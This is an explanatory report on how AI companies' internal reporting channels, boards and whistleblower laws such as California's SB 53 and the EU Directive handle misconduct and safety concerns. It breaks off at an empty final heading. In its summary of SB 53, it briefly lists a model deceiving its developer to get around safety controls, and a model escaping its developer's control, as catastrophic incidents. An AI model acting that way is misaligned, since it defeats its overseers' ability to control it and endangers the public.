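# Internal reporting channels and board responses to misconduct allegations at AI companies

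## What staff report, and who in an AI company can act on it

An internal reporting channel is any route a company gives its staff to report wrongdoing or danger: a line manager, the human resources (HR) department, a compliance team, a hotline, or the board of directors. Banks, hospitals and factories have had such channels for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are mostly much younger, and their staff use the same channels to report very different problems, from a bullying manager to the risk that a new model could help someone build a weapon. The response depends on the kind of report and on who has the authority to act on it.

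### Three kinds of report

Workplace misconduct means harassment, bullying or discrimination. Suppose an engineer tells HR that her team lead comments on her body in private meetings and took her off a project when she objected. She is a complainant, someone who reports harm or wrongdoing done to them.

Legal or financial misconduct covers fraud, bribery, false accounts and other breaches of the law. An accountant at a start-up might notice that the sales team booked a customer's free trial as signed revenue a week before a funding round. He has lost nothing himself. If he reports it, he is a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger that affects others.

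A safety concern is a report that an AI system, or a decision about one, may cause harm. For example, a company might plan to release a model after two days of testing whether it can help with biological weapons, while a researcher there thinks the tests need two weeks. No law or company policy sets how long the tests must last.

The engineer and the accountant have each reported misconduct, meaning they allege that somebody broke a law or a company policy. An investigator can collect messages, ledgers and witness accounts, compare them with the rule, and decide whether the allegation is substantiated, meaning true in whole or in part. In the researcher's case, everyone may agree on the facts but disagree about whether two days is enough. An investigator trained to look for a breach will find none and close the file. Her report has to reach someone who understands the tests and can still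 change the release date.

In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of a similar gap in the law, where protections for people who disclose breaches of existing law might not cover people who raise catastrophic risks. He thought even a law that protected reports about public health might not cover a danger such as AI systems that become very good at persuasion.

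A safety concern can also be a misconduct report if the company has broken its own written rules. Several developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for managing severe AI risks. If the researcher's company had promised two weeks of testing in its framework, an ordinary investigator could deal with at least the misconduct part of her concern.

Real cases are seldom as clear-cut as invented ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has compiled a number of them. In a November 2025 lawsuit, a former Google Cloud director alleges that a supervisor marginalised and blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's conduct, including intoxication at work. Google had not responded to a request for comment. In 2021, an employee of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, said that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her. She went public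 after the company, by her account, ignored her complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager and, about three months later, dismissed her for "spreading false information". A vice president who had resigned over the affair denied ignoring her complaint and sued her for defamation.

Some employee concerns, such as those in a July 2025 leak from xAI, are hard to classify. The company had asked more than 200 employees to film their faces and conversations to train its chatbot, Grok, to recognise emotions. Some of them worried about consent forms that gave xAI "perpetual" rights over the material. The person who first receives a report like this could treat it as a legal complaint about privacy, a workplace grievance or a concern about the product, and that choice determines who reads it next.

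### From manager to board

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a corporation's board chooses and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage everyone else. Almost everyone a worried employee is likely to approach therefore works, directly or indirectly, for the chief executive.

| Who | What they can do with a report | What limits them |
| --- | --- | --- |
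| Manager | Settle small disputes, change duties, pass the report on | May be the subject of the report, or close to the subject |
| HR | Investigate workplace complaints, recommend discipline | Works for the executives; can rarely judge a safety test |
| Legal team | Preserve evidence, advise on duties, hire outside investigators | Has the company as its client, whoever made the report |
| Compliance team | Run the hotline, track cases, check conduct against policy | May have few staff and no direct line to directors |
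| Chief executive | Discipline or dismiss almost anyone, delay a release | Cannot credibly judge a report about themselves |
| Directors | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive, order an independent investigation | Work part-time and rely on executives for information |
| Board committees | Examine one field closely: an audit committee oversees accounts, compliance and, usually, serious complaints | Have only the powers that the board gives them |
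| Investors | Vote on directors; in private companies, sometimes hold a board seat | Seldom hear of a single case |

Escalation, which means passing a report to someone with more authority, matters most when the usual recipient has a stake in the outcome. In December 2025, Transformer criticized OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy because its channels ran through the company's legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Transformer saw this as a major conflict of interest. Lawyers know the rules on retaliation and can often keep an investigation confidential, but these are stronger reasons to involve them than to make them the only channel for reports.

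### Who controls the company

The powers of directors, board committees and investors vary between leading developers because their founders and investors have divided the votes differently.

The most familiar arrangement is founder control, in which founders keep a majority of the votes after outsiders have bought most of the shares. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) describes this as common in founder-led technology companies. It gives founders some protection from investors and from directors, who can investigate a controlling founder but know that the founder can usually vote them out. Among the large AI developers, xAI is the clearest example. It now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to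 control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Google, which bought the London laboratory in 2014 and itself belongs to Alphabet. Staff benefit from long-established HR and compliance departments and from having a publicly traded parent company. But Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing, and a safety concern about one model must pass through many layers of management before it reaches them. Outsiders see little of this process. Neither Alphabet nor Meta answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish whistleblowing policies for AI.

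OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. The Foundation controls the Group, which, as a public benefit corporation (PBC), must weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. That power comes from special voting rights, since the Foundation held only 26% of the equity when the structure took effect in October 2025, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for other investors and for current and former staff. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, says that only the Foundation can appoint Group directors, but that others can also remove them.

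Most of the same people sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. They include the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom an earlier board dismissed in November 2023 and who returned within days, and two heads of banks, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom the Foundation added in July 2026. The exceptions are two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who observe the Group's board without a vote. An employee who distrusts the company's directors and appeals to the Foundation will therefore be appealing mostly to the same people. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but said of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

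OpenAI has a separate process for safety concerns. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a delegate then decides whether to release it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano joined in September 2026, sits above them. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It could therefore act on a report like the researcher's without finding that anybody broke a rule. Stokel-Walker cautions that having the right to intervene does not mean the committee will use it.

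Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, divides control between a trust and the company's seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes four of the seven directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through an entity called Founder LLC. Those matters include electing the other three directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the listing. Public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) pointed out.

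The Trust began with one director of five, under the original plan set out in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It gained its majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust still has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and can only choose directors who might. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. If so, its directors may be better placed to handle a misconduct report than a dispute over testing.

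Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and its lead independent director is Reed Hastings, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq's rules excuse the company from some requirements for independent committees. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The arrangement is lawful and the company disclosed it. But a report about any senior executive needs to end up with someone outside the founding group, most obviously Hastings or the audit committee. It is less clear who has the final say on a safety concern. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer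 to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

### What rapid growth changes

Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. At least four in five of its staff had been there for less than two years. If one employee in a hundred makes a report each year, the yearly caseload rises from nine to 53, and many of the people handling it are also new. An employee who would once have taken a problem straight to a founder may no longer know one. Any start-up that hires quickly faces these problems, but few companies have hired at such a pace. Headcount alone does not prove that Anthropic's HR department fell behind.

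A company's board grows more slowly than its workforce. Anthropic's board grew from five seats to seven between 2023 and 2026, and two of the seven directors run the company. Start-ups commonly have small boards of founders and investors, with few directors independent of both. Anthropic differs in that it reached a valuation above a trillion dollars with a two-member safety and risk committee.

Staff also have a lot to lose. On September 30, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, The Business Times reported. About $73 billion of that had vested, meaning the holders had worked long enough to use the options. Employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit unvested options, which made up the other $46 billion. After the listing, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the annual results.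 It is unclear how the wealth is spread. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million each. The research firm Sacra estimates about 2,800 people, including former staff, but counts only vested equity before tax.

In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. Low turnover may mean that people are content, but it may also mean that some who would otherwise object are waiting for their shares, and the turnover figures are consistent with both. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, OpenAI was still unlisted in July 2026, with a debut possible in 2027, so its staff could not yet sell shares on a stock exchange. Most of them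 work "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer suggests that the prospect of losing future payouts may keep them quiet. Start-ups everywhere pay in shares, but sums this large are rare.

Like other start-ups, AI developers guard trade secrets, but they also withhold much of what an outsider would need to judge a safety concern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and testing before release. A researcher who thinks two days of testing is too little cannot easily show the results to a specialist elsewhere, and a journalist has no public record to check her account against. The danger may even come from a model that the company uses only internally. Some of the secrecy is defensible, since detailed results on biological weapons could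 help someone trying to make them. Secrecy about the reporting channel itself is harder to defend. The AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which urges companies to publish their reporting policies, told Transformer that one AI company had answered its campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

Finally, the researcher has few other places to work, and those employers are often connected. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI systems with human interests, founded a non-profit in the same field, went on to evaluate models for the US government, and now helps to oversee OpenAI. Google holds a stake worth more than $100 billion in its competitor Anthropic, which leases computing power from SpaceX. Someone who reports a prominent manager at one developer could meet that manager's former colleagues,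 or the same investors, at the next. These are single examples, and a researcher whom several rivals want to hire can have less to lose by speaking up. HR officers and accountants can look for work in almost any industry, so the small job market mainly affects technical specialists, who are also the people most likely to notice that a model is unsafe.

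## What the law requires and whom it protects

Many statutes protect even at-will employees from retaliation, which means harming someone at work because they reported a problem or helped an investigation. Each statute covers only certain people, certain kinds of reports and certain recipients, so even a truthful report can go unprotected. Far fewer laws require a company to set up an internal reporting channel. As of December 2026, California's is the only U.S. law that requires one for reporting the dangers of AI.

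### California's law for AI developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law's ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must provide an internal reporting channel.

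In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is now out of date. SpaceX's billions of dollars in revenue now count towards the $500 million revenue threshold for xAI. Anthropic and Google earn far more than that, so the only possible doubt is whether they meet the computing threshold. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so an employee may not be able to tell whether the law covers her employer.

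The law's main protection covers a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that leads to injury or loss of property. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons clearly fits this definition. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could also cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. The courts may have to decide how broadly the definition applies.

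SB 53 protects covered employees of frontier developers who report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct it. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them from doing so. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

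The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
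- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help, however large. It also leaves out AI systems that become very good at persuasion, the danger that Iskander Haykel feared the law would not cover.

SB 53 widens the range of violations that employees can report by turning some of a company's promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about how it carries the framework out. Every frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has failed in any of these duties can report it as a violation.

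The internal channel at a large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company is not required to share the reports and responses with that person.

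The exception lifts the duty to show the accused the report, but does not forbid anyone to show it to them. Other officers, who may work for the accused, still receive it. The law also requires only a "reasonable" process and lets the company choose who runs it. The Institute warns that employees may stay silent if the in-house legal team runs it, or an executive who could be the subject of a report. If a company decides on a release within days, a quarterly cycle could mean that its directors read the objection after the model is already in use.

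SB 53 doesn't protect everyone who can use the channel. Good faith is enough to file a report, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. An honest employee with little evidence could therefore follow the process correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, while the Institute puts the maximum state fine for retaliation at $10,000. An employee can also sue for damages over retaliation.

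The law makes it harder for a company to keep staff ignorant of their rights. Every frontier developer must either display a notice of these rights at work or send covered employees a written one each year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counted this requirement among the law's useful features, along with its protection for internal reports.

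### Older state laws, and two new ones

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a statute or regulation and reports it to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague able to investigate. An accountant who finds a free trial booked as signed revenue is protected as soon as he tells his manager. An employee outside the safety team who reports that her company has broken SB 53 is also protected, because SB 53 leaves these older rights intact.

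Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of dangers that break no rule. It also lets employers act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, which at an AI company can include test results and training methods. SB 53 has no matching trade-secret exception for covered employees' reports.

New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but neither is in force yet. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definitions as California's SB 53 but has no section on whistleblowers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day and follows California's whistleblower rules almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents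 the Illinois act as going beyond California's in requiring an anonymous process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, but SB 53 already requires all three.

The general whistleblower laws of these two states matter more for staff reports. New York's Labor Law section 740 protects someone who reasonably believes that an employer's practice breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers former employees and individual contractors. Before going to a public body, the person must normally try to notify a supervisor and give the employer a chance to correct the practice. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and a reasonable belief that the supervisor would conceal the problem.

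Illinois's Whistleblower Act also covers substantial and specific dangers, and requires only a good-faith belief. An employee can report to a supervisor, a senior officer, a board member or a government agency. Neither state requires her to show that more than 50 people could be hurt. California, where most of the leading developers are based, has the most detailed law on AI whistleblowers, but its general whistleblower law is narrower than those of the other two states.

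The states also differ in who can enforce the rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while the New York and Illinois AI acts expressly give private individuals no right to sue. Employees in those two states would have to rely on general whistleblower law instead.

### Fraud reports and the federal gap

No federal statute specifically protects people who report dangers from AI, though the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would. Federal securities law can protect them if the problem also involves deceiving investors. A company that told investors it had finished safety tests it never ran might have committed fraud, and an employee could report that. If the company ran poor tests but described them accurately, securities law would offer the employee little protection.

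Even for fraud, an employee's legal protection can depend on whom she tells. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets a whistleblower sue in federal court and recover double back pay, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations to senior management and lost his job before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the statute's definition and held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had reported only inside the company.

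The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect internal reports of shareholder fraud, but it applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities. The employee must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, a deadline Somers missed. The act also requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential, anonymous ones from staff. Anthropic came under that requirement when it listed in November 2026. The accountant, whose start-up is private, would have to rely on state law unless he went to the SEC.

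The SEC may also pay a whistleblower who supplied original information 10% to 30% of what it collects in a case that brings in more than $1 million in penalties, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to obstruct a report to the SEC, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. But awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and the SEC has made enforcing the rule less of a priority.

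Under a newer Department of Justice programme, a company that receives an internal complaint about a crime can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it if it reports the matter promptly and within 120 days. The company remains eligible even if the whistleblower reaches the department first. Whistleblowers, however, can earn an award only for information the government does not already have. As Debevoise observes, this gives employees a reason to go to the department without telling their employer. Together with *Digital Realty*, the programme works against companies' requests that staff raise problems internally first.

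### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law. Private companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel for reporting breaches of EU law in areas such as financial services, product safety, public health and privacy. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up on it. Within three months of the acknowledgement, the company must tell the person who made the report what it has done or plans to do, and why.

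Unlike SB 53, the Directive lets each country decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, and its rules on internal channels do not require anyone to inform the board. But it protects far more people, including the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, former workers and people who work under contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of a report. People who report need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they may go to a public authority without telling the company first.

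The Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the act on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office had opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that people who used it in the first months had to rely mainly on confidentiality for protection, unless another EU law already covered them.

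Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers connected with a provider of general-purpose AI can use the tool in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within 14 whether it has authority over the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

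European law also helps safety staff because the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who says a company has tested too little may therefore be alleging a breach of the law. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it complies with the rule's wording.

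Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. British law does not require every employer to have an internal reporting channel.

### Harassment, arbitration and secrecy

Complainants rely on different laws. Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act, which bans sex discrimination at work, applies to employers with at least 15 employees. California's ban on harassment applies to employers of any size. Many companies weakened these rights in practice through the contracts they gave new staff. One common clause sent every dispute to arbitration, a private hearing with no jury and usually no public record. Another barred employees from disclosing confidential matters or criticising the company.

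The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act of 2022 lets people who allege either take the case to court even if they signed an arbitration clause beforehand, though they can still choose arbitration. The act does not cover complaints that concern only race, age or unpaid wages, and courts have disagreed about how to handle lawsuits that combine harassment with other claims.

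The Speak Out Act stops courts from enforcing a secrecy clause or non-disparagement agreement in a sexual harassment or assault dispute if the employee signed it before the dispute arose. Under the act, secrecy terms in a later settlement can still bind the employee. But in California, once someone has filed a harassment or discrimination claim in court or with an agency, a settlement cannot require secrecy about the facts behind the claim, although it can keep the amount confidential. A California severance agreement also cannot stop a departing employee from discussing unlawful acts at work.

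California rules require employers with five or more employees to adopt a written harassment policy that provides for impartial, timely investigations and lets employees complain to someone other than their immediate supervisor. These rules are separate from the laws on arbitration and secrecy above, none of which requires a company to have a reporting channel.

### The coverage compared

| Law | Whom it covers | Which reports | Must the company have a channel? | Deadlines |
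| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53; catastrophic risks | Yes, an anonymous one, at large frontier developers | Monthly update to the reporter; quarterly report to officers and directors |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | No | None for handling a report |
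| Labor Law 740 (New York) | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to the public | No | Two years to sue |
| Whistleblower Act (Illinois) | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to staff or the public | No | None for handling a report |
| AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois, from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Violations of the act; catastrophic risks | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
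| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | People who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | No | Usually six years to sue |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Mainly staff of listed companies | Shareholder fraud; violations of SEC rules | Yes, for accounting and auditing complaints at listed companies | 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor |
| Directive 2019/1937 (EU) | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants and others | Breaches of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act | Yes, with 50 or more workers | Acknowledgement in seven days; feedback in three months |
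| Harassment law (US and California) | Employees: from 15 staff under federal law, at any size in California | Harassment and discrimination | Not under federal law; a written procedure in California from five employees | Up to 300 days to file with the federal agency; three years in California |

### Who falls through

If the engineer whose team lead commented on her body works at a 40-person start-up in San Francisco, federal and state harassment law both cover her. Her employer cannot force her to arbitrate the harassment claim or use a secrecy clause she signed on her first day to stop her from talking about the harassment. SB 53 does not apply to her complaint. The EU Directive would not help even if the company were in Paris, because its general threshold is 50 workers and it does not list ordinary workplace harassment as a breach.

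An employee in California who wants to complain about her team lead may struggle to find somebody safe to tell. The state's rules entitle her to report to someone other than him, but at a company of 40 the other person named in the policy may be a founder who hired him. She has strong rights if she sues, but a fair hearing before then is much less certain.

Contractors can know as much as employees but have much less protection. AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. If a self-employed biologist in California finds that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers her report. A court might decide that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract is its employee. If a staffing agency employs the biologist, section 1102.5 may also bind the company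 where she is placed, but only for reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 does not protect evaluation firms, and a developer can decline to renew a firm's contract.

The biologist would be better off in New York, where section 740 covers individual contractors and dangers to public health. In the EU, the law would protect her if she reported a breach, but a company has to open its internal channel only to its own workers, so she might have to report to the AI Office first.

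The researcher who wants longer biological-weapons tests has the hardest case. If she works in California for a large frontier developer that promises two weeks of testing in its safety framework, releasing the model after two days would violate SB 53, and the law protects her when she reports it. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the company shortened the promised tests before the release, it would remove the violation she could most easily point to.

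Without a broken promise, she must rely on the rule about catastrophic risk. That rule clearly covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but she does not know whether this model can. She objects that two days of testing cannot show whether it is safe, while the law requires reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. The less her company tests, the less evidence she has. Under the broader laws of New York and Illinois, she would not have to meet the 50-person threshold, but those laws also require a specific danger.

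Legislators have a reason to limit whistleblower protection to reports of legal violations. A judge can compare a company's conduct with a written rule more easily than decide how much testing a new model needs, and few employers would want every technical disagreement to become a possible lawsuit. But the limit leaves people who work with new risks less protected, because the rules do not yet cover what they see. A duty to test adequately, such as the one in the AI Act, helps by giving a researcher a rule to cite. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but European law is unlikely to protect her from being fired.

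A protected report may still achieve little if the danger it describes is lawful. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The company's own executives and directors are the people most able to give the researcher her two weeks.

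## Designing the channel: scope, recipients, anonymity and deadlines

A company that opens a reporting channel has to decide who may use it, what they may report, who will read the reports and how soon the reporter gets an answer. The law settles some of these questions, and companies settle the rest in written policies, which most AI developers keep private. OpenAI (2026) has published its full Raising Concerns Policy, last revised on January 12, which covers misconduct and AI safety. Anthropic has published a narrower policy for reporting violations of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026). The RSP, now in version 3.4, also contains the main rules for handling these reports.

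### Who may report

OpenAI opens its channel to employees, interns, agency staff and anyone else who provides services to it. The self-employed biologist whom California law leaves unprotected could therefore use it. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against her, but she may not be able to enforce that promise. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for companies to publish these policies, points out in its review, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), that a company policy creates no enforceable rights unless it explicitly grants them, and that American employment contracts usually preserve management's discretion.

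Under a footnote in OpenAI's policy, agency workers report to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. That makes sense for a quarrel between two agency workers, but it works less well if contractors ran a safety test badly, because the report would go to an agency that wants OpenAI to renew its contract.

Companies differ more in the reporting options they give former employees. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI developers, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that former employees had fewer ways to report because some contacts, such as an HR representative, exist only for current staff. Anthropic said it placed no such limits on former employees or contractors. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic's RSP policy also seems to let research partners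 and outside evaluators report.

Former staff can speak more freely than people who still need the job, though some will be in a dispute over severance and none can see what has changed since they left. Letting them use the channel puts little burden on the company, because an investigator can close a weak report. A former employee who cannot use it may call a journalist instead.

### What they may report

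OpenAI sorts reports into two categories, misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The researcher who wants two weeks of biological-weapons tests can therefore use the channel even if nobody has broken a rule. Most of the statutes don't give her that option.

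OpenAI also discourages some reports. It asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, it says, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is fair advice for someone who has lost an argument about product design, but a junior researcher might read it as a request to drop a concern, since most bad decisions were also discussed and had reasons behind them.

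Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of the RSP. Unpublished policies cover harassment, fraud and other misconduct. A separate channel can send technical reports straight to someone who understands them, but the reporter has to classify the problem before she knows much about it. Anthropic reduced that burden a little in a revision published on March 24, 2026, which added more ways to report and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP (Anthropic, 2026).

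Gathering evidence can get a reporter into trouble. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes media leaks and taking documents outside its IT system, unless the law protects the act. A researcher who emails test logs to her private account so that nobody can delete them might be reported for misconduct herself. She would be safer telling the handler where the logs are and asking the handler to preserve them.

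### Who receives the report

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Managers must pass on the reports they receive. Having several recipients lets most people find one they trust, but related reports can end up with different people. Three managers might each settle a complaint about the same team leader without learning of the other two. OpenAI has Compliance track reported concerns centrally to address this.

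OpenAI prefers to hear safety concerns in ordinary meetings about research and product launches. Staff who are uncomfortable with that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said people could also report to a board member or board committee. The policy's list of example contacts doesn't mention directors, so an employee who relies on the policy may never learn of that option.

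At Anthropic, reports of RSP breaches go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the framework. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, held the post when AIWI reviewed the policy in December 2025. The RSP requires at least one alternative recipient, an executive who does not report to the RSO.

### How anonymously

A confidential report hides the reporter's name from everyone except the recipient, whereas an anonymous one hides it from the recipient too. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside company that runs hotlines. OpenAI says it cannot see technical data that might identify anonymous users of its Integrity Line, but can still send them questions through it. An outside hotline only collects the report, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's own staff decide what to do with it.

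The main objection to anonymous reports is that investigators cannot follow up on vague ones, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. Two-way messaging answers this objection because investigators can send questions to the anonymous reporter. Anonymity may also make it harder for the accused to respond, although investigators can usually check documents and dates without knowing who supplied them.

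Technology does little to protect a reporter's anonymity when only three people knew about the problem. A rule against trying to unmask the reporter then matters more, and OpenAI seems to have dropped its own. The first published version of its policy (OpenAI, 2024) forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the 2026 version contains no such ban. AIWI also noticed that OpenAI's promise to ask for consent before revealing a reporter's identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union.

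### How fast the company must answer

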